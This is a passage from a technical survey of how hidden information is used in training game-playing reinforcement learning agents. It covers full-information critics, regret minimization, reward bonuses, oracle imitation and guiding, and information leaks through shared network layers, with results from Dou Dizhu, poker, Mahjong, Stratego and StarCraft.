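for a game without a discount, where Γ is the variance of GAE's estimate caused by later moves and $L$ is the number of moves left. In matching pennies the limit is 0.25, and the flawed critic above meets it. With 100 moves left, λ = 0.95 and a variance of σ² at each, the limit is about 0.08σ. Every error the critic makes would have to stay below a twelfth of the typical swing in value from one move. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a worse critic may still help. But the theorem doesn't promise an improvement in a long game with an ordinary network.

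Step 1 also requires listing every possible action, which is impossible with AlphaStar's $10^{26}$ choices. In Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one "landlord" plays against two cooperating "peasants", a player can have up to 27,472 plays. Fan and Farina split each play into a series of smaller choices with at most 35 options each.

### What VRPO gained, and how much came from hidden inputs

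Fan and Farina built Q-boosting into PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far one update can move the probability of an action. They call the result VRPO, for variance-reduced policy optimization. Its critic takes every player's history as input. The policy trains only on fresh games, while the critic also trains on games from the last 64 batches. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from uniform play. Each round of training took 4% to 9% longer than with the same algorithm using an ordinary full-information critic.

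The first tests of VRPO used three games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, with 23 to 52 million information sets each. Two are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces, and a player who tries an occupied square loses the turn. The third is Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and bid on them. With five training runs per method, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of four tuned policy-gradient methods.

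Two of those methods, IPPO (independent PPO) and MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), differ in the critic's inputs. IPPO's critic receives only the acting player's information, while MAPPO's receives every player's. Comparing them isolates the effect of the hidden information, except that MAPPO's critic also needs a larger network to process it. The table gives each method's exploitability at three values of λ, and lower is better.

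| Game | λ | IPPO | MAPPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0 | 0.180 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| Dark Hex | 0.95 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.079 |
| Dark Hex | 1 | 0.139 | 0.116 | 0.078 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.090 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.95 | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.090 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 1 | 0.126 | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| Liar's Dice | 0 | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.95 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.092 |
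| Liar's Dice | 1 | 0.112 | 0.121 | 0.084 |

At λ = 0, giving the critic the opponent's hidden information lowered exploitability by 41% in Dark Hex, 52% in phantom tic-tac-toe and 13% in Liar's Dice. At λ = 0.95, the gain shrank to 9% and 3% in the first two games, within the variation between runs, and the informed critic did slightly worse in Liar's Dice. In all three games, λ = 0 was the best setting for MAPPO and the worst for IPPO. The informed critic's predictions are apparently accurate enough for training to rely on them, and a low λ then keeps out the noise from later moves.

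These effects are much smaller than AlphaStar's 60 percentage points, but that figure is a win rate, and the games here last at most 18 steps. A policy can learn more from the final result of a short game, and a blind critic has less history to retain. Fan and Farina don't explain the reversal in Liar's Dice. One possible cause is the card noise that an informed critic leaves in the updates, since the opponent's hidden dice often decide that game.

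At λ = 0, the two $Q$ terms in VRPO's formula cancel, which leaves $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the same estimate MAPPO uses. VRPO was still 12% to 25% less exploitable than MAPPO. Removing the noise of later moves can't explain that part of its lead, so it must come from a better critic. VRPO's critic learns a value for each action and averages those values using the policy's latest probabilities, and it trains on more past games. The paper doesn't test these two differences separately at λ = 0.

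The 15% figure also depends on the settings. When each method used the best of four strengths for the penalty that pushes play toward uniform, VRPO's lead over the best competitor was 9% in Dark Hex, 14% in phantom tic-tac-toe and only 3% in Liar's Dice. With the weakest penalty, VRPO was the most exploitable of the five methods in every game, so it still needs careful tuning despite its less noisy updates.

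For larger games, Fan and Farina compare VRPO with other programs. In Dou Dizhu, they tested it against PerfectDou, the previous best program, whose makers trained it with MAPPO and a hand-designed training signal. VRPO used only game results as its training signal and took about the same number of training steps. Over 100,000 deals, each played twice with the roles swapped, it won by 0.152 ± 0.004 points per game, where a landlord's basic win is worth 2 points. It overtook PerfectDou after about 40% as much training.

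The other large game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, against the 2022 version of Slumbot, a strong poker program. Across a million hands, VRPO won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. If the 19 is one standard error, as elsewhere in the paper, the lead is 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to rule out a tie. VRPO did not search ahead during play. Early in training, its advantage estimates also had a much smaller spread than those of IPPO or MAPPO.

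Both results come from less random versions of the strategies that training produced. In Dou Dizhu, the agent always played its most likely move. In poker, Fan and Farina sharpened the probabilities so that the agent seldom made unlikely moves, which removed behavior left over from exploration. A sharpened strategy may do better against a fixed program but be easier for an adaptive opponent to exploit.

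### Full-information values in regret minimization

The choice between using the values as they are and correcting them also arises in counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the family of algorithms behind the superhuman poker programs. CFR plays many rounds against itself. After each round, it calculates a regret for every action in every information set. The regret is how much more the player would have earned by taking that action there than by following the current strategy, weighted by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play lead to that point. CFR adds up these regrets over the rounds and, in the next round, plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If calling has a total of 3 and folding has 1, the player calls 75% of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy across rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

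Computing exact regrets requires a pass through the entire game. In large games, the program has to sample lines of play instead. It then divides each result by the probability of having sampled it, which is called importance weighting, so that rare lines count properly. If a player reached a position through five choices that it samples 10% of the time each, the program multiplies the result by 100,000. The estimates are correct on average but very noisy.

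DREAM, a 2020 algorithm, reduces the noise with a value function $q(s,a)$, whose input $s$ is the complete record of the game, hidden cards included. For actions that the program didn't sample, the estimate is $q(s,a)$. For the sampled action it is

$$q(s,a) + \frac{v' - q(s,a)}{\xi(a)}$$

where $v'$ is the estimated value of what followed and $\xi(a)$ is the probability of sampling the action. Suppose $q$ is 0.5, what followed is worth 1, and the program samples the action 10% of the time. The estimate is 0.5 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.5 in one game out of ten and 0.5 in the other nine. The average is 1, as it should be, whatever number $q$ gives. A better $q$ only shrinks the swings. But DREAM also multiplies by an importance weight for reaching the position in the first place, and no value function can shrink that.

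McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, dropped both corrections. Their algorithm takes the regret directly from the values:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid h)\, q(s,a')$$

This is the estimate Q-boosting starts with, before its corrections. Without importance weights, regrets add up faster at positions that are reached more often. ESCHER makes this harmless by sampling the moves of the player being updated from a policy that stays the same in every round, which is uniform in the experiments. The regrets in each information set are then off by a constant factor, which doesn't change the proportions in which CFR plays the actions. If the sampling followed the current strategy, the factor would change from round to round and some rounds would count too much.

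McAleer and colleagues prove that if the values are exact and the sampling policy gives every action some chance, then with high probability the total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. The bound is worst for positions that the sampling policy rarely reaches. Errors in the values add to the regret in proportion to their size, and because ESCHER never checks the values against sampled results within an update, a persistent error keeps shifting the strategy in the same direction.

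McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of the regret estimates during the first five rounds of training, for ESCHER, DREAM and two hybrids.

| Estimator | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Dark Hex, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ESCHER | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| ESCHER plus DREAM's correction for the sampled action | 41 | 330 |
| ESCHER plus the weight for reaching the position | 14 million | 200,000 |
| DREAM, with both | 46 million | 530 million |

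Part of the gap comes from scale, because the importance weights enlarge the regrets as well as the noise. But a neural network still has to fit those numbers, and targets that differ by factors of millions make its training unstable.

In practice, the benefit grew with the size of the game. In three small games, where the program could look up exact values, ESCHER's exploitability was about the same as DREAM's. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the two learned networks were also close. In 5 × 5 Dark Hex, ESCHER was clearly better, and in Fog of War chess it won more than 90% of its games against DREAM, which played no better than a random player. The chess result is weaker evidence than the win rate suggests, because the networks received only the current view of the board, with no memory of earlier moves, and McAleer and colleagues say that none of the methods could learn a strong strategy that way.

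ESCHER's low-variance estimates require extra training, because it retrains the value network in every round on games played only for that purpose. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, judged that accurate values took too much computation and returned to DREAM's correction. They dropped the weight for reaching the position by training their networks on advantages instead of regrets. Their estimates therefore resemble those of the hybrid in the table with variances of 41 and 330. Their value network learns by averaging over the policy's next actions, as in Q-boosting.

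The other change gives early rounds less weight. Before adding a new round's advantages, the algorithm sets negative totals to zero and multiplies the rest by a factor that starts at one half in round 2 and reaches 0.99 by round 11. Mistakes from the first rounds, when both players are still nearly random, therefore fade quickly. A second version also predicts the next round's advantages and adds them to the totals before choosing a strategy.

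Xu and colleagues tested both versions on eight small games with four runs each, and in most of them exploitability fell faster than with DREAM. On flop hold'em, a poker game with two betting rounds, they played 20,000 matches against five rule-based opponents. The new algorithms won 11.6 ± 1.2 and 11.3 ± 0.9 chips on average, while DREAM lost 2.0 ± 3.1. Removing the full-information value network slowed learning in the four games where they tried it. That supports using such values at all, but the comparison doesn't include a baseline that receives only the player's own information. They also didn't compare against ESCHER, so whether to trust the values or correct them remains open.

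### A critic trained on imagined games

Every method so far needs a simulator that supplies the full state. *NashDreamer* instead trains mostly on games generated by its own learned model. The model has to receive both players' actions, because with only one player's actions it can't separate the rules from the opponent's habits. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs, a model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the error of a model given only one player's grew during training.

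For each player, a recurrent network compresses that player's own observations and actions into a learned information state. The critic receives both players' states, which are trained to jointly reproduce the model's summary of the whole game. Its input therefore contains a record of the player's history and nearly everything hidden from that player, much like the input to a history-state critic.

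The test measured how much real play each method needed, with ten runs per method. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the method regularised Nash dynamics reached its usual final exploitability with about a quarter of the real games when it used the learned model. In Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards, the estimated exploitability after equal training was 0.17 with the model and 0.36 without it. In Battleship, the model helped a different policy method but not regularised Nash dynamics.

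In Leduc poker, a six-card game, the model didn't learn the initial deal properly, and even after tuning it sometimes dealt both players the same card. With the default settings, training on imagined games gave a worse policy than training on real ones. A critic trained on imagined games can receive both players' states and still learn values for impossible deals. The main experiments vary the source of the games but never only the critic's inputs, so they don't show how much the second player's state contributes.

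### Stratego without a full-information critic

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and more than $10^{33}$ arrangements are possible. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its value function appears to receive no hidden information. One network takes the board as input and produces both the move probabilities and a forecast of a win, loss or draw. Because this network is also used against human opponents, its input can't include the pieces they are concealing.

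The program therefore reached superhuman play with a critic that couldn't see the opponent's hidden information, in a game with far more of it than poker. The training run cost less than $8,000 and used about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program. Sokota and colleagues credit the way they matched the size of each update to the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy random, with both large at the start and small at the end. They also trained only on moves with a large estimated advantage, which made each round about 2.5 times faster and improved the final policy. They didn't try a full-information critic, so nobody knows whether one would have made training cheaper.

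Ataraxos uses the true positions of the hidden pieces to train a second network, the belief network, which learns from self-play games to predict them. Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from this network, plays out 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves, and averages the value forecasts for each candidate move. It then applies one more policy update, for that decision only. Ataraxos therefore averages over a learned belief while it plays, whereas Cai and colleagues do so during training.

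This search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. With a cruder belief, based on an opponent who moves at random, the rating was 2148. The penalty that keeps the updated policy close to the original network had a bigger effect. Without it, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search. The forecasts depend on the assumption that both sides keep playing like Ataraxos, and Sokota and colleagues found that an update without the penalty exploits quirks of that one opponent that other players don't share. Value estimates from self-play depend on the same assumption during training, which is one reason small, penalised steps matter there too.

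The paper also reports a Dou Dizhu agent that, without search, beats PerfectDou by 0.152 ± 0.004 points per game and the older DouZero by 0.286 ± 0.004. Adding search raised the margin over PerfectDou to 0.199 ± 0.015. VRPO's scores are identical to those without search, and both of its authors also worked on Ataraxos, so the two papers very probably describe the same network and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

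## When hidden information reaches the reward or the policy

The critic's inputs affect how accurate and noisy the policy's updates are, but the goal is still to win using only what a player can see. Some of the strongest card-game programs also put hidden information into the reward, or into the policy's own input for part of training. Their designers report faster learning, but either choice can change what the agent learns, even with a perfect critic.

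### A bonus computed from everyone's cards

*PerfectDou* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for Dou Dizhu, where one Landlord plays against two Peasants and the first player to empty their hand wins for their side. The policy receives the player's own hand, the cards each player has played, the last 15 moves and the number of cards left in each hand. The critic receives all of this, the other two hands and the smallest number of plays that would empty each of those hands.

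The same count supplies a bonus during the game. Let $N$ be the smallest number of plays that would empty a player's hand if nobody interfered. The Landlord's distance behind the closer Peasant is

$$D_t = N_t^{\text{Landlord}} - \min\left(N_t^{\text{Peasant 1}},\, N_t^{\text{Peasant 2}}\right)$$

After each round of plays, the Landlord earns $-l\,(D_t - D_{t-1})$, where $l$ is a scaling factor, and each Peasant earns half that amount with the opposite sign. Suppose the Landlord needs 5 plays and the Peasants need 3 and 7, so $D$ is 2. If the Landlord makes a play that neither Peasant can beat, $D$ falls to 1, so the Landlord earns $l$ and each Peasant loses $l/2$. Only the closer Peasant counts, so the other can break up their hand to help their partner without losing any bonus.

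PerfectDou does not discount rewards, so over a whole game everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -l\,(D_t - D_{t-1}) = l\,(D_0 - D_T)$$

The deal fixes $D_0$, so play affects the total bonus only through $-D_T$. If the Landlord wins, $-D_T$ is the number of plays the closer Peasant still needed. If the Landlord loses, it is minus the number of plays the Landlord still needed. The total therefore depends on the margin of victory or defeat, not only on who won. A safe bonus requires the function of the state, here $D$, to be zero once the game is over, and this one does not meet that condition.

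Maximising the margin and maximising the chance of winning can require different moves. Suppose the Landlord can choose a cautious line that always wins, with the closer Peasant one play from finishing. A risky line wins 60% of the time, with the closer Peasant six plays from finishing, and otherwise loses with the Landlord two plays from finishing. The average margin is 1 for the cautious line and 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 for the risky one, so the bonus alone favours the risky line.

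PerfectDou also trains on the actual score, which favours the cautious line. Before any doubling of the stakes, a Landlord wins or loses 2 points, so the cautious line averages 2 points and the risky line 0.4. The combined reward still favours the risky line if each play of margin is worth more than about 0.9 points. The published settings list a scale of 50 for the bonus but none for the score, so the balance between them is unclear. In the last stage of training, the designers removed the bonus and trained on the score alone. This restores the right objective, but a policy can keep behaviour it learned earlier if it no longer tries the alternatives.

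Yang and colleagues trained four versions for a billion steps each and tested them over 100,000 deals against DouZero, an earlier program trained for about ten billion steps.

| Critic's input | Bonus | Win rate | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hands | yes | 52.4% | +0.014 |
| Player's own information | yes | 48.6% | −0.057 |
| All hands | no | 54.0% | −0.201 |
| Player's own information | no | 34.6% | −0.709 |

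Showing the critic all the hands raised the win rate by 19 percentage points without the bonus, but by only 4 with it. This is probably because the bonus already carries hidden information into training, since nobody at the table could compute it. Only the version in the last row used no hidden cards.

Adding the bonus to the full-information critic lowered the win rate slightly and raised the points. It is unclear why the bonus should help with points, since it doesn't count bombs, the plays that double the stakes. Yang and colleagues think the version without the bonus risks too much of its score trying to win one more game. But that version also trained on points, so it may just have learned more slowly. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, and that variation alone could explain a win-rate gap of 1.6 percentage points. After 2.5 billion steps, the complete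 PerfectDou beat DouZero by 0.130 points per game. Fan and Farina's VRPO later beat PerfectDou after training only on game results, so the bonus isn't necessary for strong play.

A reward built from changes in a forecast can also be sound. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for Japanese Mahjong, a four-player game in which a match lasts 8 to 12 rounds and only the final ranking counts. A player with a big lead may sensibly let someone else win the last round, so the score of a single round is a poor signal. The researchers trained a network on the games of top human players to forecast the final reward from the scores so far, and rewarded each round with the change in that forecast. When these changes are added up, the intermediate forecasts cancel here too, but the forecast after the last round remains. It should be close to the real reward because the final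 scores are known by then.

Li and colleagues also suggest using the hidden tiles to judge how hard a round was and rewarding hard wins more. Subtracting a number that depends only on the deal from the reward would be harmless, because no action can change the deal, but multiplying the reward by such a number could change which action looks best. In the queen hand from the discussion of noise, the opponent always bets and is equally likely to hold the King or the Jack, and calling is right. If the reward counted hands against the King more than three times as heavily as hands against the Jack, folding would look better.

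### Copying a player that sees the cards

In the Queen hand, an oracle calls when the opponent has the Jack, winning 2 chips, and folds when the opponent has the King, losing 1. It earns +0.5 on average. A policy that learns by copying the oracle sees the same Queen and the same bet in every example, but the oracle calls in half of them and folds in the other half, so the copy learns to call half the time. Calling is worth 0 on average and folding −1, so the copy earns −0.5. Always calling earns 0, the most a player can earn without seeing the opponent's card.

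The oracle therefore does one chip better than its copy. Half a chip of that difference comes from seeing the card, which no training can let the deployed player do. The other half comes from a mistake that the copying introduced.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule. The policy that best imitates the oracle is the oracle's average behaviour over everything the player can't see:

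$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[\pi_{\text{oracle}}(a \mid s)\right]$$

Averaging an oracle's good actions can produce a bad policy. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first opens only with a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every game. The oracle sees the order and picks the door that gives 2. An agent trained to copy it can't see the order, so it picks one of those three doors at random and averages −2/3, when it could have learned the code and received 1. Further training with ordinary reinforcement learning may not fix this, because the agent first has to unlearn the habit and then find the whole code by chance.

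More data doesn't help either. Cai and colleagues construct one-move problems, with rewards between 0 and 1, in which a perfect copy of an oracle falls short of the best possible policy by almost $(1-\gamma)/4$. Here $\gamma$ measures how much the observations reveal about the hidden state, from 0 to 1. They also find that copying works, and needs only a moderate number of games, when the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the new state exactly, because a player can then always work out what the oracle sees. A card game fails this condition from the first deal, since a player's own cards don't determine the opponent's.

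Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured the damage in small simulated tasks. In Corners, an agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 60 moves to reach a target corner. The oracle, usually called the teacher in this line of work, knows which corner is the target, but the student doesn't. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the squares around it, while the student sees only three squares ahead and has to turn to see more. In CollectHealth, the agent has to process a much larger observation. The table shows how often the student succeeded, averaged over five training runs.

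| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the teacher's recorded moves | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger: ask the teacher what to do wherever the student ends up | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| COSIL: reinforcement learning plus a bonus for agreeing with the teacher | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| SITT: penalise the teacher for moves the student can't match | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |
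| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The first result is about what a student would get by walking to a random corner and stopping. The teacher never visits a wrong corner, so it never shows the student how to go on to the next one, although 60 moves are enough to check all four. When the students received the teacher's observations, all the methods matched the teacher or came close, so the missing information caused the failures. Learning without a teacher beat all four earlier methods in Corners and TunnelVision.

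Several remedies exist:

- Weihs and colleagues train a second network to imitate the teacher from the student's observations. Where it succeeds, the student mainly copies the teacher. Where it fails, the student mainly learns from rewards. In the queen hand it would fail. If the weight on copying fell to 1/16, the student would settle on calling about 97% of the time and lose 0.03 chips per hand instead of 0.5.
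- RAIL changes the teacher. It trains the teacher on a compressed code that contains only what the student could also work out, so the teacher never learns a plan that depends on the rest.
- *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) covers problems where the student gets no reward signal. The designer states in advance how costly exploration is likely to be, and the student weighs that cost against the demonstrations.
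- The expert can train under harder conditions than the real task. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found that an expert trained with extra noise in its motors was sometimes a better one to copy. Whether copying beat ordinary reinforcement learning depended on how randomly the hidden state changed.

None of these tests includes an opponent that looks for weaknesses. In a real game, the other player can also exploit a copy's errors. In full Kuhn poker, for example, the copy calls too rarely, which makes bluffing profitable.

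### Strategy fusion in search

Copying averages the oracle's actions. Programs that search ahead can make a related mistake with the oracle's results. Such a program often deals out the hidden cards at random many times, solves each deal as if everyone could see everything, and averages the answers. In the queen hand, the result depends on whether it averages before or after choosing:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a Q(s,a)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0.5, \qquad \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\left[Q(s,a)\right] = \max(0, -1) = 0$$

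The left-hand value is for a player who chooses after seeing the card, and the right-hand value is for the real player, who can't see it. At the moment of the call, a search program decides correctly if it averages the value of each action and then picks the action with the higher average. The error appears one move earlier. Suppose the player could leave with 0.2 chips before the bet. A program that values the hand at 0.5 will stay, and can then earn 0 at best. This is the same strategy fusion as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, and according to *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games* (2017), the error spreads back to the estimates for earlier decisions.

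*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* addresses this by treating the cards as known only from a later point in the search, so the nearest decisions use the right-hand formula. Its gains were largest in the games where strategy fusion matters most.

*ScrofaZero* (Shi, Li and Sun, 2021) carried the open-card assumption into training. The program learned Gongzhu, a four-player game in which players try to avoid taking certain cards, with all the hands face up. In real play it samples possible hands, gives more weight to those that fit the other players' moves, searches each one, and averages the action values. A simplified version beat the strongest of their hand-written programs by 60 points a game, and the program also defeated expert human players. But Shi and colleagues concede that this training may underrate bluffing. A bluff can't fool anyone who sees every card,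 so the network gains nothing by learning to bluff. Unlike a full-information critic, this network sees the hidden cards when it chooses its moves, so it learns to play a version of Gongzhu without hidden information.

### Withdrawing the hidden tiles

Suphx gives hidden information to the policy and then takes it away. Each Mahjong player holds up to 13 hidden tiles, and more lie face down in the wall, so an average information set contains more than $10^{48}$ full states. Li and colleagues first trained an oracle that received all the tiles. They report that simply training a normal player to copy it did not work well. Instead, they turned the oracle itself into a normal player, a method they call "oracle guiding". If $x_n$ is the information a player may see and $x_o$ is the hidden part, the policy during the transition is

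$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x_n,\, \delta_t\, x_o)$$

where $\delta_t$ is a random mask. Each hidden input passes through with probability $p_t$, and otherwise the policy receives a zero. Over training, $p_t$ falls from 1 to 0.

Unlike in copying, the policy learns from the results of its own moves throughout training. When the mask hides the opponent's card in the queen hand, the program tries calling and folding, finds that calling loses less, and learns to call every time. After $p_t$ reaches zero, the hidden tiles no longer affect the objective and can affect only the point from which the normal player starts.

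That starting point can still be bad. In the earlier scouting game, the player can give up 0.1 of reward to learn the opponent's build before choosing a counter, which makes scouting worth 0.9. If the policy will also receive the build directly with probability $p$ on the second move, not scouting is worth $0.5 + 0.5p$, so scouting is better only when $p$ is below 0.8. Early in the transition, the policy learns not to scout, and it has to relearn scouting later. If it has almost stopped trying to scout by then, this could take a very long time. Suphx has some protection, because its training program adjusts a bonus for randomness to keep the policy's choices from becoming too predictable. Li and colleagues introduced this adjustment to keep training stable.

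After $p_t$ reaches zero, the program cuts the learning rate to a tenth and discards any move whose importance weight is above a threshold. This weight is the ratio of new to old probability, which V-trace caps at 1. If the older policy chose a move 2% of the time and the current one would choose it 40% of the time, the weight is 20, and one lucky game could change the policy a lot. Without these safeguards, training was unstable and brought no further improvement.

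To measure the benefit, Li and colleagues trained agents with and without oracle guiding for 1.5 million games each. Each agent then played a million games against three copies of a weaker program. The guided agent ranked higher, but the paper shows the gain only in a plot. The error bars come from resampling the test games, so they reflect the luck of the deal but not variation between training runs. Both agents used reinforcement learning only to choose discards, and a network trained on human games made the other decisions.

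The full program played 5,760 games on Tenhou, the main online platform for Japanese Mahjong. Its stable rank, an estimate of long-run strength, was 8.74, compared with 7.46 for top human players in the same room and about 6.6 for the two best earlier programs. It discarded the tile that completed an opponent's winning hand in 10.1% of rounds, compared with 11.4% and 12.2% for those programs. An agent that still played as if it could see the opponents' tiles should discard such tiles more often. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the oracle contributed.

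Luo, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced DouDiZhu Card Game Strategy Using Oracle Guiding*, applied oracle guiding to DouZero. DouZero has no separate critic. One network estimates the value of each play, and the program makes the play with the highest estimate, so any hidden input must be removed before the program can play a real game. Luo and colleagues multiplied the input for the other players' cards by a number that fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20 days of a 30-day run, instead of dropping inputs at random. A network can partly compensate for a shrinking input by enlarging its weights, so it may keep relying on the hidden cards until that number is near 0.

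They used one graphics processor and compared their agents with a copy of DouZero trained on the same machine for the same time:

- With oracle guiding alone, the agent beat this copy but lost to the public version of DouZero, which had far more training.
- An agent that kept the hidden cards for all 30 days also failed to beat the public version, which shows how limited the training was.
- A second change, which limits how far each update can move a value estimate, brought an agent level with the public version without any hidden cards.
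- With both changes, the agent won by 0.104 ± 0.041 points per game over 10,000 deals.

The comparison suggests that guiding adds about 0.1 points once the updates are stable, which fits the experience with Suphx that withdrawing the hidden information needs safeguards. But the interval covers only variation from the deals, and Luo and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

Dropping hidden inputs can also fail. In *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent trained with inputs dropped purely at random performed poorly across different starting positions and random seeds. A more elaborate dropout method came closest to matching the performance of an agent with the full view.

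### Predicting hidden information instead of receiving it

Hidden information can also serve as a training target. The network receives only what the player has seen and learns to predict the rest, with the true values as labels. Because the hidden information is never an input, it doesn't have to be removed after training.

Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018), in *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, used hidden information as a training target in StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of the game AlphaStar plays. Every five seconds, their network chose which of 25 prepared strategies a bot should follow. An LSTM summarised what the bot had seen. From this summary, one branch of the network predicted the chance of winning with each strategy, and another predicted how many units of each type the enemy had. The errors of both branches trained the LSTM, which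 encouraged it to retain clues about the enemy's army.

The network first trained on 2.8 million recorded games, then played against a set of bots. The table gives win rates against those bots and two others it had never played. "Memory" means hand-written rules kept a list of enemy units that had gone out of sight.

| Input and training | Training bots | Locutus (new) | McRave (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
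| No switching of strategy | 79.3% | 38.7% | 55.6% |
| Visible units | 87.8% | 63.5% | 70.6% |
| Visible units, plus prediction | 87.9% | 57.9% | 72.3% |
| Memory | 88.6% | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| Memory, plus prediction | 88.8% | 60.0% | 72.5% |

Predicting unit counts made the estimated chances of winning more accurate during the first stage. It made almost no difference against the training bots, and the differences against the new bots are within the standard deviations of 3 to 8 percentage points. The predicted counts followed the true ones closely in the two games that Gehring and colleagues plot. Prediction may have helped little because the network could already choose well among 25 strategies without knowing the enemy's exact army.

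*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) passed predictions of the hidden state directly to the modules that planned a StarCraft bot's strategy and tactics. This significantly raised the bot's win rate against several strong bots. A side task that only shapes the agent's memory gives it less incentive to use what it has learned.

If an opponent has either 20 aircraft or none, with equal chances, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict 10, which is never the true number. Predictions also depend on how the training opponents play. For some facts, such as the opponent's card in the queen hand, the player has no evidence to predict from. Still, prediction can't give the policy information that a player lacks, and if the network is large enough, the side task doesn't change which policy is best. If the memory is small, the task can take up space needed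 for other things. Gehring and colleagues had to choose the task's weight with some care, since their value estimates got worse when they made it ten times larger or smaller.

### Layers that the policy and the critic share

Designers often let the policy and the critic share their first layers to save computation and train those layers on more signals. Hidden information can then reach the policy in two ways.

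Hidden information can reach the policy through a mistake in how the network is connected. If the opponent's cards enter a layer whose output the policy also uses, the policy can learn to depend on them. It will then look very strong in training but play badly or not at all when the cards are missing.

RAIL shows how strongly training pushes in this direction. Its teacher and student have separate first layers that feed a shared encoder, which turns either view into a code, and one policy acts on that code. Training repeats three steps:

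1. The teacher plays, and the program records both views of every moment.
2. The program holds the policy fixed and trains the encoders. Codes for the same moment should match, codes for different moments should differ, and the policy's current choices should change as little as possible.
3. The program holds the encoders fixed and trains the policy on the rewards.

Mammadov and colleagues then let the policy's training signal change the encoders as well. The teacher still solved Corners every time, but the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28%. It also fell from 100% to 18% in TunnelVision and from 98% to 71% in CollectHealth. Training on the rewards had led the encoder to pass on facts that only the teacher could see, because those facts help the teacher win. When the signal was blocked, a separate network trained to predict the target corner from the teacher's code was right 25.4%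 of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It predicted the agent's own position, which both views contain, perfectly. Blocking the signal worked in these tests, but Mammadov and colleagues have no proof that it always will.

The second, less direct way is through memory that the policy shares with the critic. Suppose the hidden inputs enter only the critic's own layers, but the critic's errors still adjust the shared memory. The policy remains a function of the player's history, so it can't act on a hidden card. But the critic's inputs affect what the memory learns to keep. Without hidden information, the critic's forecasts depend on inferring the enemy's army, so its errors train the memory to do that. A critic that receives the army directly doesn't need clues about it, so its errors train the memory to keep what the critic still lacks, such as the player's own plans. An informed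 critic can therefore leave the policy with a poorer memory for scouting, unless the policy's own updates or a prediction task make up for it. None of the experiments above measures this effect on its own.

Both problems have the same remedy, which is to separate the networks after the memory and let information flow in one direction only:

```
player's view ---> shared layers ---> memory ---> policy

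|
                                  (no gradient)

v
hidden information ---> own layers ---> critic
```

The critic reads the memory, but its errors don't train the memory, as in the drone experiments by Louette and colleagues. PerfectDou separates its inputs in a similar way. Its critic reuses the policy's layers for the player's own information and has extra layers for the other hands. A designer can let the critic's errors train the shared layers, but should then test whether the policy has become worse at remembering what it has seen.

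A simple test for wiring mistakes is to replace the hidden cards in a recorded position with others that fit the same history and compare the policy's probabilities, which should be identical. The test can't detect a memory that the critic has trained badly, because a policy with such a memory also gives the same probabilities for every hidden hand.

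## Testing whether hidden training information distorted the deployed player

Replacing the opponent's cards in a recorded position catches a policy that reads them directly, but not one that has learned to scout too little or that bluffs badly because its training opponents could see its cards. Those faults show up only in how the policy plays. A developer can look for them with six tests, ordered roughly from least to most effort. All but the first need a game in which hidden information affects how a good player should act.

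### Picking a game that can fail the agent

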